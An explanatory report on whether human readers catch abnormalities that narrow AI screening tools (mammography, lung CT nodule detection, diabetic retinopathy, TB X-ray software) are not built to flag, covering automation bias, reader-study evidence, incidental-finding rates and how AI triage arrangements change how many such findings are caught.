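# Whether human reviewers catch what narrow AI screening tools are not built to find

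## Narrow AI tools and the people who read screening images

Screening looks for disease in people who have no symptoms. Health services screen for breast cancer with mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, and for lung cancer with CT scans, which show the chest in X-ray slices. They also photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to find damage that threatens sight. In a growing number of programmes, artificial intelligence (AI) software helps people interpret these images.

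Much AI screening software is built to detect one disease or a short, fixed list of diseases, but the images show more. A chest CT, for example, also shows breast tissue, the heart, the spine and the top of the abdomen, any of which may be abnormal. Programmes often rely on a human reader to notice whatever the software does not cover. How well readers do this is separate from how accurate the software is, and researchers have measured it far less often.

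### The programme and its readers

*A short guide to cancer screening*, published by the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2022, describes the screening test as one step in a longer pathway. Staff identify and invite eligible people, carry out the test, refer those with an abnormal result for diagnosis, and tell the rest that their result was normal. People with a normal result may get another invitation after an agreed interval, such as two years. So a person whose abnormality nobody reports is reassured, and WHO warns that a false negative can lead people and their doctors to ignore important symptoms. Reporting every oddity would also do harm, because false alarms cause anxiety, needless investigations and extra work for diagnostic services that may already be stretched.

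The reader is the person who interprets the image. In England's breast screening programme, that may be a radiologist, a breast clinician or a radiographer with advanced training. Under the national guidance, *Breast screening*, last updated in March 2024, every reader should report at least 5,000 cases a year, including at least 4,000 screening cases.

Double reading, in which two readers interpret the same mammogram, is mandatory in England. A service can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, although paperwork sometimes reveals it. The readers decide whether to return the woman to routine screening or recall her to an assessment clinic, where staff take further images, examine her and, if necessary, take a biopsy. When the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel makes the final decision. Some services also arbitrate cases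 that both readers found abnormal, to reduce a high recall rate.

*Breast screening* states that an arbitrator can cut unnecessary recalls but cannot make the reading more sensitive. An abnormality that both readers miss will not normally reach the arbitrator.

European guidelines also recommend double reading, but several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). That shortage is a large part of AI's appeal.

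### What the tool puts in front of the reader

A narrow tool is AI software that flags one condition, or a short fixed list of conditions, on one type of image. These conditions are its target findings, and any other abnormality visible on the image is a non-target finding. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) list several kinds of imaging software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. One kind highlights possible lung nodules (small round spots that may be early cancers) on chest X-rays. Another helps radiologists locate and characterise lesions that may be cancer, and a third moves urgent cases up the queue.

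Narrow AI screening tools usually produce a score, a set of marks, or both. The mammography software in MASAI, a large randomised trial, gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious regions, as Conti and colleagues describe. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the examination, which is known as triage. Readers looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. A mark or score that draws attention to a place on the image is called a prompt. When nothing on the image reaches the software's threshold, the reader sees no prompt, a low score, or a line of text saying that the software found no disease.

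In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) gave radiologists a chest CT from clinical practice and instructed them to mark every nodule of 3 mm or more. The study did not involve AI. The scan showed 11 lung nodules, enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across. The mass appeared on 17 of the 66 slices and was about thirty times the size of the smallest nodules.

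Suppose a nodule tool had processed that scan. At its best, it would have circled 11 nodules, perhaps with a score beside each, and marked nothing on the breast. On a scan with the same breast mass but clear lungs, it would correctly have reported no nodules. A hurried reader could easily take "no nodules" to mean "normal".

Chest scans can show breast cancers. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* covers 84 that were visible on CTs taken before the patients were diagnosed. Radiologists had missed 64.3% of them in their original reports. These were contrast-enhanced scans, not lung screening scans, so the percentage does not apply directly to lung screening.

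Radiologists would call the breast mass an incidental finding. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, define the term as a finding that may matter clinically but is not the primary target of the search. A lung nodule is the primary target when the reader is checking for lung cancer, but an incidental finding when the reader is checking for pneumonia. Whether a finding is incidental therefore depends on the purpose of the examination, while a non-target finding is one the software is not built to detect. The two categories mostly overlap in screening, but enlarged lymph nodes in the chest can be an exception. They can be a sign of lung cancer, so lung screening is meant to find them, but a nodule tool will not flag them. Wu and Wolfe note that radiologists are normally expected to report incidental findings, even though many turn out to need no action.

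### A missed target is a different failure from a non-target finding

An AI-supported reading can go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. The tool may miss its own target, as when a nodule tool does not mark a nodule, or the image may show something the tool cannot flag, such as a breast mass. Developers can reduce missed targets with more training data or a lower flagging threshold, but neither change will make a nodule tool flag a breast mass.

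An absent mark also means something different in each case, and a little arithmetic makes this plain. Imagine 1,000 people in lung screening, of whom 10 have a nodule that needs attention. The tool flags 9 of those 10 scans, and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. The usual measures of accuracy follow from these invented figures:

- Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition: 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
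- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged: 891 of 990, or 90%.
- ROC area summarises performance over every possible threshold for raising a flag. An area of 0.95 means that if one picks a scan with a nodule and a scan without one at random, the tool gives the higher score to the scan with the nodule 95 times in 100.

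The tool leaves 892 scans unflagged, and only one of them contains a nodule. A person's chance of having a nodule was 1 in 100 before the tool ran, and it falls to about 1 in 900 if the tool doesn't flag their scan. The lack of a flag is therefore evidence, though not proof, that the person has no nodule.

Now suppose that 5 of the 1,000 people have a visible breast mass. The tool's flags do not depend on the breast, so the unflagged scans contain masses at the old rate, still about 5 per 1,000. The absent mark has told the reader nothing. (There is a small exception where the two conditions go together, as when a breast cancer has spread to the lungs and formed nodules there. No programme should lean on it.)

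The accuracy figures don't reflect this gap. If the tool doesn't flag a scan with clear lungs and a breast mass, that scan counts among the 891 correct negatives and raises the tool's specificity. Even if a tool reached 99% sensitivity and specificity for nodules, those figures wouldn't tell a buyer how well it detects problems elsewhere in the chest.

Prevalence also affects how often a flag is right. Petrick and colleagues point out that sensitivity, specificity and ROC area stay the same when testers add diseased cases to a test set, provided that only the proportion of disease changes. But in the invented programme only 9 of 108 flags are right, about 8%, while in a test set of 500 scans with nodules and 500 without, the same tool would be right in 450 of 500 flags, or 90%. A reader who first uses the tool on a test set like that will learn to trust its flags far more than is justified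 in screening.

### Automation bias

This kind of trust is called automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of error.

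An error of commission is accepting a wrong output. For example, the tool marks a blood vessel as a nodule, the reader accepts this, and a healthy person comes back for another scan. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it. In a plausible example invented by Conti and colleagues, the tool marks nothing on a mammogram during a busy session, and the radiologist signs it off as negative without a further close look, missing a small mass with spiky edges.

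That mass was the software's own target. Definitions of "omission" differ on whether it also covers non-target findings. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a joint statement by European and North American societies, describes omission as failing to notice, or disregarding, the failure of an AI tool. A nodule tool that leaves a breast mass unmarked has not failed, so the statement, read strictly, excludes the case that matters most here. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* defines omission more broadly, as failing to act because there was no prompt, which includes the breast mass. The broader definition is more useful for a screening programme because the patient is equally badly off whether or not the tool was built to find what was missed. However, evidence about missed target findings cannot be assumed to apply to non-target ones.

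Some working conditions make these errors more likely. The joint statement lists rapid reading with many quick decisions, which is typical of screening. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. If so, the wording a tool uses when it finds nothing matters, because readers may respond differently to "no nodules detected" than to "normal".

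AI does not cause every miss that occurs while it is in use, because readers also miss things without it. They overlook plainly visible things while their attention is on another task (inattentional blindness), and they miss further abnormalities once they have found one (satisfaction of search). Most of the radiologists whom Williams and colleagues asked to mark nodules without software did not report the breast mass. To measure how much a tool increases or reduces such misses, researchers have to compare reading with and without it.

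### Why so much of the evidence comes from reader studies

In a reader study, several readers interpret the same set of cases under different conditions, typically once without the AI output (unaided reading) and once with it (aided reading). Researchers check the answers against a reference standard to compare the conditions. Testing the software alone is quicker and cheaper, but it cannot show how people use the output. Petrick and colleagues explain that the FDA generally requires testing with users when a user has to interpret the device's output.

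Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) describe a typical design in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Ten radiologists read colon CT scans from the same 107 patients, with and without software that detects polyps, growths that can develop into colon cancer. The readings were two months apart so that the radiologists would not remember the cases, and each radiologist read the scans in random order. A panel of experienced radiologists with access to colonoscopy reports had determined that 60 patients had polyps and 47 did not.

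The results show that ROC area can mislead. With the software, one radiologist's sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points while specificity fell by 15. Mallett and colleagues count that as a clinical gain, because patients and doctors care more about missed polyps than about false alarms, yet the radiologist's ROC area went down. Another radiologist gained nothing in sensitivity and only 4 points in specificity, but had one of the largest rises in ROC area. These readers were picked to illustrate the problem, but its cause is general. ROC area depends on how confident readers say they are, and the radiologists mostly gave confidence scores only where they believed they saw a polyp. For one of them, changing the scores on just two false positives moved the area from 0.84 to 0.96. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the decision threshold, which is how sure a reader must be before reporting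 an abnormality, and they describe what would happen to patients at that threshold. Anyone evaluating human review should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity first.

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, mainly because disease is rare in screening. In MASAI, standard double reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 participants, so finding 100 cancers that way would require screening nearly 20,000 people. Researchers would then have to wait for the missed cancers to be found. For a reader study, they gather the diseased cases in advance and know the diagnoses from the start.

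More than half the patients in the colon study had polyps. People tend to miss things that are rare, as Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, so readers may do better in such a study than in a screening clinic. The colon study also had a reference standard only for polyps, the software's target, so it cannot show whether the software changed detection of anything else. Studies of unexpected findings have a further limit, because a finding can surprise each reader only once. Williams and colleagues put the breast mass in the last scan of the session and asked about it afterwards, so each radiologist supplied a single observation.

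### The order of the work

Setting up the human check, or judging whether an existing one works, involves six tasks, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. List the abnormalities that can appear on the image and that the tool cannot flag. For a nodule tool on chest CT, breast masses and enlarged lymph nodes both belong on the list.
2. Trace the route of each image and establish which ones a person sees, how many people see them, and whether they look before or after the AI output appears.
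3. Estimate how often readers miss the listed findings, unaided and aided, and keep those estimates apart from figures on the tool's own target.
4. Choose safeguards that address the misses one expects, at a cost in time and false alarms that the programme can bear.
5. Test the whole arrangement before launch, with cases that contain non-target findings and readers who do not know which cases those are.
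6. Monitor the live programme for non-target findings that come to light later, and go back to the images to see whether they were visible at the time.

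## Listing what the tool cannot flag

The list starts from the software's intended-use statement, the manufacturer's formal account of what the product detects, in which people and on which images. Someone who reads these images professionally then writes down the other findings they can show and marks those that would change a patient's care. Each product needs its own list, because two products for the same screening programme can leave out different findings.

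Retinal photography is a good example. *Ocular biomarkers* (Martin, Cook and colleagues, 2024) summarises the approved uses of three products that read the same kind of photograph. DR Grader was approved in 2018 "to detect only referable diabetic retinopathy", meaning damage from diabetes that is worse than mild. RetCAD is approved for diabetic retinopathy and macular degeneration, in which the central part of the retina deteriorates. Eyetelligence is approved for both of those and glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. A clinic using DR Grader therefore has to list macular degeneration and glaucoma as conditions the tool cannot flag. A clinic using Eyetelligence can leave those two off, but it still has to list blocked retinal veins and everything else outside the three diseases.

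None of these approvals covers the whole retina, and Martin and colleagues state that a complete assessment still needs a human expert. A reader working with DR Grader has to judge everything on the photograph except diabetic damage, and that work goes undone unless the clinic assigns it to someone.

A finding belongs on the list unless the intended-use statement names it, even if the tool sometimes flags it by accident. Martin and colleagues ran the three products on photographs of patients from a hypertension clinic, and at least one product reported diabetic retinopathy in 29 people who did not have diabetes. Retinal specialists found clinically useful signs of disease in 28 of the 29, mostly damage from high blood pressure. But the products differed widely, with DR Grader flagging 24 of the 29 people and Eyetelligence flagging 8. The specialists also graded only these false alarms, so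 the study does not measure how much disease the products missed.

### What else the images show

Published rates of incidental findings are easy to misread because some count scans and others count people. In the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial of the 2000s, 18% of CT scans had a significant incidental finding, according to *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*. But participants could have three yearly scans, and 33.8% of participants had such a finding at least once, according to *Significant Incidental Findings in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Gareen, Gutman and colleagues, 2026).

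**Low-dose CT for lung cancer** has the longest list and the best figures. *Implementation of the NHS England Lung Cancer Screening Programme over 5 years* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for 114,430 people. The English programme requires software that detects lung nodules, and a thoracic radiologist reports every scan. Per 1,000 people, radiologists recorded coronary artery calcium in 478, aortic valve calcium in 321, and moderate or severe emphysema (destruction of the lung's air sacs) in 121. Findings that might be another cancer were much rarer: about 10 liver or spleen lesions per 1,000 people, 9 kidney lesions, 8 adrenal lesions, 4 suspicious breast lesions and 4 masses in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. The true rates are probably higher, because these figures include only what radiologists wrote down.

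The number of findings that need action is harder to establish. Bonney, Pascoe and colleagues (2025), in *Incidental findings during lung low‐dose computed tomography cancer screening*, used one research checklist at five Australian hospitals and one Canadian hospital. Experienced chest radiologists judged that 167 per 1,000 Australians had a finding that needed follow-up, but only 45 per 1,000 Canadians. Vertebral abnormalities show how such a gap can arise. Radiologists recorded them at fairly similar rates, in 88 per 1,000 Australians and 110 per 1,000 Canadians, but wanted follow-up for 76 per 1,000 in Australia and 2 per 1,000 in Canada. Patients' spines are unlikely to differ that much, so the gap probably reflects what each country's radiologists thought worth pursuing.

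An incidental finding belongs on the list only if the tool is not built to flag it. In a lung screening programme for American veterans, *Identification and management of incidental findings* reports a median of seven incidental findings per scan, but the most common was multiple lung nodules, which a nodule tool is built to flag.

**Retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease** show fewer other findings, but a larger share of them lead to a referral. Bastos de Carvalho, Ware and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network*, describe a Kentucky programme in which retina specialists read photographs sent by local clinics. In every 1,000 examinations of adequate quality, the specialists suspected macular degeneration in 50, saw signs of glaucoma in 25 and found a blocked blood vessel in 6. They referred 152 per 1,000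 for diabetic disease and 77 for something else. A tool limited to diabetic retinopathy would therefore leave roughly a third of the disease referrals to the human reader. (These are examinations, and about a quarter of the patients had more than one.)

Chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) show the heart, ribs and spine as well as the lungs. In a national survey in Kenya, field staff sorted 62,484 X-rays into normal, suggestive of TB, and "abnormal other". *If not TB, what could it be?* (Mungai, Joekes and colleagues, 2021) reports that specialist radiologists re-read a sample and judged about half of the "abnormal other" films to be normal. The most common abnormality they found was an enlarged heart, in 23.1% of the re-read films. That percentage cannot be applied to everyone screened, because field staff had called fewer than one in five films abnormal. The radiologists did not re-read the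 films that field staff had called normal, so the survey cannot show what those contained.

*Tuberculosis screening during the 2015 European refugee crisis* covers 705 people. X-rays suggested TB in 14 people, while 54 had other findings, including 20 with traces of an old infection and 11 with skeletal abnormalities such as untreated fractures.

TB software can also flag other diseases by accident. *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores* covers people in Zambia and South Africa whose X-rays scored high on CAD4TB, a TB detection program, but who had no confirmed TB. Their X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, enlarged hearts and masses that looked malignant, among other things. So if a TB test is negative after a high score, someone still has to work out what caused the high score. The study included only high scores, so it cannot show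 how often the same diseases get low ones.

**AI assessment of a single skin lesion** has a different gap. Even a perfect reading of the photograph cannot find a cancer elsewhere on the body. *Identification of Incidental Skin Cancers Among Adults Referred to Dermatologists* (Omara, Wen and colleagues, 2020) covers 4,726 people whom family doctors had referred urgently to two English hospitals, where dermatologists examined their whole skin. Of the 1,117 skin cancers, 242 were not the lesion that had prompted the visit. Most of these were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, but 25 were melanomas, about half of them at the earliest stage.

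The study did not involve AI, but it suggests who most needs a full skin examination. When the original lesion looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, 83 per 1,000 patients had a cancer elsewhere, compared with 17 per 1,000 when it looked benign. A photograph-only service that examines just the patients with worrying lesions would therefore find most, but not all, of these extra cancers. *Outcomes of Risk-Stratified Face-to-Face and Teledermoscopy Pathways for Skin Lesion Referrals* reports a higher rate, with 24 additional skin cancers in 201 face-to-face consultations. Patients in both studies were already under suspicion, so these rates do not apply to the general public. Omara and colleagues cite estimates that a full examination takes two to six minutes, and *Factors for not performing total body skin examinations in primary care* notes that there is no agreed guideline on who should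 have one.

**Mammography** probably has the shortest list of findings the tool cannot flag, because the programme is meant to find little besides breast cancer. The list includes calcium in the breast arteries, ruptured implants and enlarged lymph nodes in the armpit, which can come from lymphoma as well as breast cancer. A product's intended-use statement should show whether the product marks findings in the armpit. Counts like those for lung CT are hard to find, so a breast service may have to make its own from a sample of past reports.

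The table gives overall rates for the other four programmes. The London lung figures come from *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of non-malignant CT detected incidental findings* (Tisi, Creamer and colleagues, 2023), which left out findings that might be cancer.

| Programme and source | Any such finding, per 1,000 people | Needing action, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Lung CT, England (Lee and colleagues) | 675 | Not yet published |
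| Lung CT, London (Tisi and colleagues) | More than 660 | About 50 |
| Lung CT, Australia and Canada (Bonney and colleagues) | 728 | 103 |
| Retinal photographs, Kentucky (Bastos de Carvalho and colleagues) | 115 (per 1,000 adequate examinations) | 77 (per 1,000 adequate examinations) |
| TB X-ray, Kenya (Mungai and colleagues) | 82, or about 40 after expert review | Not reported |
| TB X-ray, refugees in Europe (*Tuberculosis screening during the 2015 European refugee crisis*) | 77 | Not reported |
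| Skin, urgent referrals in England (Omara and colleagues) | Not reported | 50 with a cancer or precancer, including 40 with a cancer |

### Whether screening should look for these findings

Some clinicians see these findings as a free chance to catch treatable disease. Others worry about overdiagnosis (finding disease that would never have harmed the person) and the anxiety, tests and costs that follow.

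Other cancers are the most obvious reason to look beyond lung cancer. Lee and colleagues count 525 people with another cancer, or 4.6 per 1,000 scanned. Lung cancer was roughly three times as common, at about 14 per 1,000. The figures do not show how many of the other cancers would have been found without the scan, or whether finding them on the scan helped.

In a better test, Gareen and colleagues identified incidental findings that could indicate a cancer outside the lung, such as a kidney mass, among 26,445 participants in the National Lung Screening Trial. Over up to three scans each, 68 per 1,000 participants had such a finding. Doctors diagnosed a non-lung cancer within a year of 29.6 per 1,000 scans with one of these findings, compared with 13.3 per 1,000 other scans. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, smoking, medical history and other differences.

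Findings in the urinary system were associated with a clear rise in urinary cancers. Only three breast cancers and five digestive cancers followed a matching finding, so the apparent rise in those cancers could be chance.

Sceptics can use the same data. Radiologists reported a possible sign of cancer on 2,265 scans, and 67 cancers followed within the year. For about 97% of those scans, the finding led to worry or further tests without a cancer diagnosis in that time. Of the 1,025 people who developed a non-lung cancer within a year of a scan, only 67 had a suspicious finding on it, so reporting these findings is no substitute for proper screening of other organs.

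The case for looking for heart and lung disease is different, because so much of it is undiagnosed. In the London study, 528 people had signs of scarring or inflammation in the lung tissue, and only 6 reported a diagnosis. In Australia and Canada, about a quarter of people with severe coronary calcium reported a history of coronary disease. Lee and colleagues add that most people eligible for lung screening should also qualify for preventive heart treatment, but many have not had it. Such findings can lead to cheap, well-understood treatment, unlike most small lesions in the liver or thyroid.

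There is less evidence of harm, and some of it comes from outside screening. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, cite a study of head CTs from 5,800 patients. About 10% had possible incidental findings, doctors followed up about 3%, and most of those had no direct clinical consequences. Marty, Kerber and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, reported incidental findings on 94 of 683 chest scans. They graded 63 of the 94 findings as causing the patient no impairment. Radiologists had recommended more imaging for 51 of the 94, so at least 20 of those recommendations were for findings graded as causing no impairment. But 10 of the 94 findings fell into the grades for permanent impairment.

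Bonney and colleagues give thyroid nodules as an example of a finding that can lead to unnecessary investigations. Lee and colleagues list psychological harm and extra work for family doctors and hospitals among the problems a programme must manage, but do not quantify them.

None of these studies compared people whose incidental findings were reported with similar people whose findings were not, so none can show that reporting them saves lives. Reporting a finding also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in the COVID-19 study, clinicians did not pursue the recommendation in 45 of the 94 cases. The evidence gives good reason to report a few findings that are either dangerous or easily treated, but it does not justify reporting everything.

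### Turning the answer into a short list

England's lung programme takes much the same approach. Lee and colleagues report that its protocol is to act on a finding only when the patient is likely to benefit. To apply this, a programme has to set a severity threshold for each finding and decide who does what when a finding crosses it. Tisi and colleagues published the rules for SUMMIT, the London study, and their counts show how much difference thresholds make.

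| Finding in SUMMIT | Found, per 1,000 people | When the study passed it on | Passed on, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery calcium | 642 | Never (recorded for research) | 0 |
| Emphysema | 334 | Never (recorded for research) | 0 |
| Hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) | 96 | Never (recorded for research) | 0 |
| Bronchiectasis (widened airways) | 74 | Airway more than three times as wide as the artery beside it | 1 |
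| Wedge fracture of the spine | 72 | More than half the bone's height lost | 12 |
| Interstitial lung abnormality (scarring or inflammation) | 48 | More than 10% of the lung affected, with fibrosis | 10 |
| Aneurysm (bulge) of the aorta in the chest | 28 | Always | 28 |

More than two-thirds of participants had at least one incidental finding, but only about 1 in 20 needed a family doctor to review it. About 1 in 25 potentially needed a hospital appointment, and the two groups overlap because the family doctor refers many of these patients on. Aneurysms make up more than half of the work.

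Adding one item to the list can greatly change the workload. The London study did not pass on findings of coronary calcium, whereas the national programme sends the patient and the family doctor a reminder about preventive treatment when calcium is moderate or severe. Under the national rule, the London study would have sent reminders about roughly 280 people per 1,000. That may well be worthwhile, since a reminder costs far less than a hospital referral, but a programme should work out the number before it adds the item.

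The London table leaves out possible cancers, which any reader's list needs. For a nodule tool on chest CT, the list should include at least kidney, adrenal and mediastinal masses, along with the breast masses and enlarged lymph nodes already mentioned. Each should have its own entry. In laboratory searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for a broad category of object missed it more often than people looking for specific objects, so "kidney mass" is probably a better instruction than "anything else of note". The list can still end with an open line for urgent findings that nobody thought to name.

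A tick-box for "other significant finding" is not enough. American radiologists add an "S" to a lung screening result for important findings other than nodules, but *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that the code misses some findings that radiologists recommend following up. Free-form reports vary even more. Bonney and colleagues reviewed reports from two Australian hospitals, where radiologists presented coronary calcium as needing action in 291 per 1,000 people at one and 106 per 1,000 at the other. Bonney and colleagues therefore recommend a standard reporting template.

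Readers also need permission to leave things out, since a radiologist who fears being sued will report every harmless cyst. The English programme took legal advice on its protocol, which Lee and colleagues describe as an important step in reassuring radiologists that they could safely follow it. They also stress that the protocol fits the British health system, so a programme elsewhere should not copy it unchanged. In Kenya, an enlarged heart would be an obvious finding to put on a TB programme's list, but Mungai and colleagues warn that such programmes offer little further diagnosis or care once TB is ruled out. The programme would need to arrange a clinic for these patients before asking its readers to report enlarged hearts.

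## Deciding which images a person reads

A list of findings is useful only if someone looks at the image. In most screening programmes at least one person reads every image, and in many breast programmes two people do. AI scores each image for the target disease, and a programme can use that score to send some images to fewer readers or to none. This saves radiologists' time, which is scarce, and trials suggest it can be done without reducing breast cancer detection. But it also removes chances for a person to notice something other than the target disease.

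### Four ways to divide the work

**AI alone clears some images.** The software scores each image, and anyone whose score falls below a threshold gets a normal result without a human looking at the image. Screening for diabetic eye disease has gone furthest with this approach. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Clinic staff photograph the retinas of an adult with diabetes, and the software advises either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

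In its announcement, the FDA told clinics not to use IDx-DR to detect any condition other than diabetic retinopathy. It said patients would still need a complete eye examination at 40, at 60 and whenever they had symptoms. Early glaucoma usually causes no symptoms, so someone who develops it at 45 and doesn't see an eye specialist for another reason could get a clear result every year until 60.

Researchers have proposed similar schemes for breast screening. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 study that applied software to past mammograms from 547 Swedish women with breast cancer and 6,817 without. Radiologists would not have read the mammograms of women to whom the software gave low scores, and the results suggested that this could halve the human workload.

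*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a newer proposal from Norway, based on 30,724 past examinations. It would cut human reading by about 70% and miss only 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. Norway gives each examination two readers, so the remaining 30% of readings could cover at most 60% of women, even with one reader each. Nobody would look at the images of the other women, who make up at least 40% of those screened. If non-target findings are spread evenly among the women, at least 40% of those findings would go unseen.

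Software that clears images without a human reader is less likely to miss non-target findings if it looks for any abnormality. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* covers a Danish study of nearly 2,000 past X-rays. The researchers adapted commercial software to estimate whether an X-ray was "remarkable", rather than whether it showed a particular disease. When they set it to catch 99% of the remarkable X-rays, it cleared 47.1% of the unremarkable ones. At such cautious settings, the software missed fewer critical findings than the original radiology reports, but its misses tended to be more serious for patients. Because this software is not a narrow tool, the result doesn't show that a TB or nodule tool could safely be used in the same way.

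**AI sends low-risk images to one reader and high-risk images to two.** MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, used this arrangement. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give the steps:

1. The software scores each mammogram from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of women at each score.
2. One radiologist reads mammograms scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those scored 10, and the second can see the first one's opinion.
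3. The radiologists know the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, they can also see the software's marks.
4. They recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the software has made an obvious mistake.
5. For other women they decide between recall and a normal result, and they can refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

If the software fails to produce a score, the mammogram gets ordinary double reading. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 92% of those in the AI group had a score of 1 to 9, so their mammograms had one reader instead of two. Every mammogram in the AI group was read by at least one person.

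**AI replaces the second reader.** A radiologist and the software each assess the mammogram, and any case that either one flags goes to a consensus meeting. ScreenTrustCAD tested this in Sweden with 55,000 women, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. Two radiologists still read every mammogram in the trial, and the software acted as an independent third reader, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women.

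*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The software was therefore a fair substitute for a second radiologist in finding breast cancer, but it cannot replace one for findings outside its scope.

A programme can also keep both radiologists and add the software as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that this combination did better than ordinary double reading in ScreenTrustCAD. Adding the software this way saves no reading time, but both radiologists still check every image for other findings.

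**AI assists a reader who sees every image.** England's lung screening programme works this way, as did AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's breast screening programme, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the study's detection rates as 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without.

In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In the PRAIM study, they could also use AI support. The study covered 463,094 women, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. PRAIM was not randomised, so differences between the two groups of women or their readers may explain part of that gap.

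All these detection rates are for breast cancer, the tools' target. They don't measure how a programme's choice of arrangement affects the detection of non-target findings, so the programme has to estimate that separately.

### Working out how many findings the programme will catch

Three things must happen before a non-target finding can help a patient: a person must see the image, notice the finding, and report it so that someone follows it up. The shares multiply:

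share caught = share seen by a person × share noticed if seen × share reported and followed up

In this invented example, 500 of 100,000 people screened have a non-target finding that needs action. One reader sees every image and notices 60% of these findings, or 300. Doctors follow up 90% of those, or 270, which leaves 230 without follow-up.

The next table varies the reading arrangement and keeps follow-up at 90%. All its figures are illustrative, and it assumes that non-target findings are equally common at every AI score.

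| Arrangement | Share seen | Share noticed if seen | Caught, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader sees everyone | 100% | 60% | 270 |
| AI removes 60% of images from human view | 40% | 60% | 108 |
| One reader sees everyone, but AI lowers noticing | 100% | 50% | 225 |
| Two independent readers see everyone | 100% | 84% | 378 |
| AI sends 92% of images to one reader and 8% to two | 100% | About 62% | About 279 |

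The 84% for two readers comes from multiplying their miss rates. Each misses 40%, so both miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, and at least one notices the other 84%.

When AI removes 60% of images from view, training and checklists cannot make up for the non-target findings lost, because they only help with the images a person still reads. Even a reader who noticed every non-target finding on the remaining images would catch only 180, compared with 270 when an ordinary reader reads every image.

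The loss also depends on how many readers a programme starts with. A programme that has one reader and adds AI support loses non-target findings only if the AI makes that reader less likely to notice them. A programme that has two independent readers and adopts a split like MASAI's would catch about 279 non-target findings instead of 378, a loss of roughly a quarter. Replacing the second reader with AI would leave 270. In either case, the programme's figures for its target disease might show no loss.

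Following up on findings can matter as much as reading the images. In the study of COVID-19 chest scans, clinicians did not pursue the recommendation for nearly half of the incidental findings. A programme that has one person read each patient's images would catch 150 findings instead of 270 if the follow-up rate were 50% instead of 90%. A programme should find out how many reported findings lead to action before it spends money on a second reader.

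For this calculation, an image counts as seen only if a person has looked at all of it. A radiologist who opens a chest CT and checks only the nodules on the software's list has not looked at the breasts or kidneys, so the scan does not count as seen.

### Where the arithmetic may be wrong

The table assumes that non-target findings are as common in low-score images as in the rest. That is reasonable when the finding is unrelated to the target, such as a kidney mass on a scan that a nodule tool has scored, but less so when the finding looks like the target. TB software gives high scores to some people with other lung diseases, and retinal software has classified damage from high blood pressure as diabetic damage, so a reader is more likely to see those images.

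If the 40% of images that people still read held 60% of the non-target findings, the programme would catch 162 instead of 108. If they held only 25%, it would catch about 68. A programme can check its own share by running the tool on past images with known non-target findings and counting how many of those findings were in images that no person would have read.

The MASAI trial offers a rough real-world comparison. Its radiologists could recall a woman because she reported a symptom, such as a lump, if they could not safely call her mammogram normal. Lång and colleagues report 125 such recalls among the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Women with scores of 1 to 9 accounted for 114 of these recalls (91%) and made up 92% of the group, so symptoms led to recall at nearly the same rate in both reading routes. Symptoms differ from non-target findings, but the software's score takes neither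 into account. If the software had cleared the low-score women by itself, someone else would have had to act on their symptoms.

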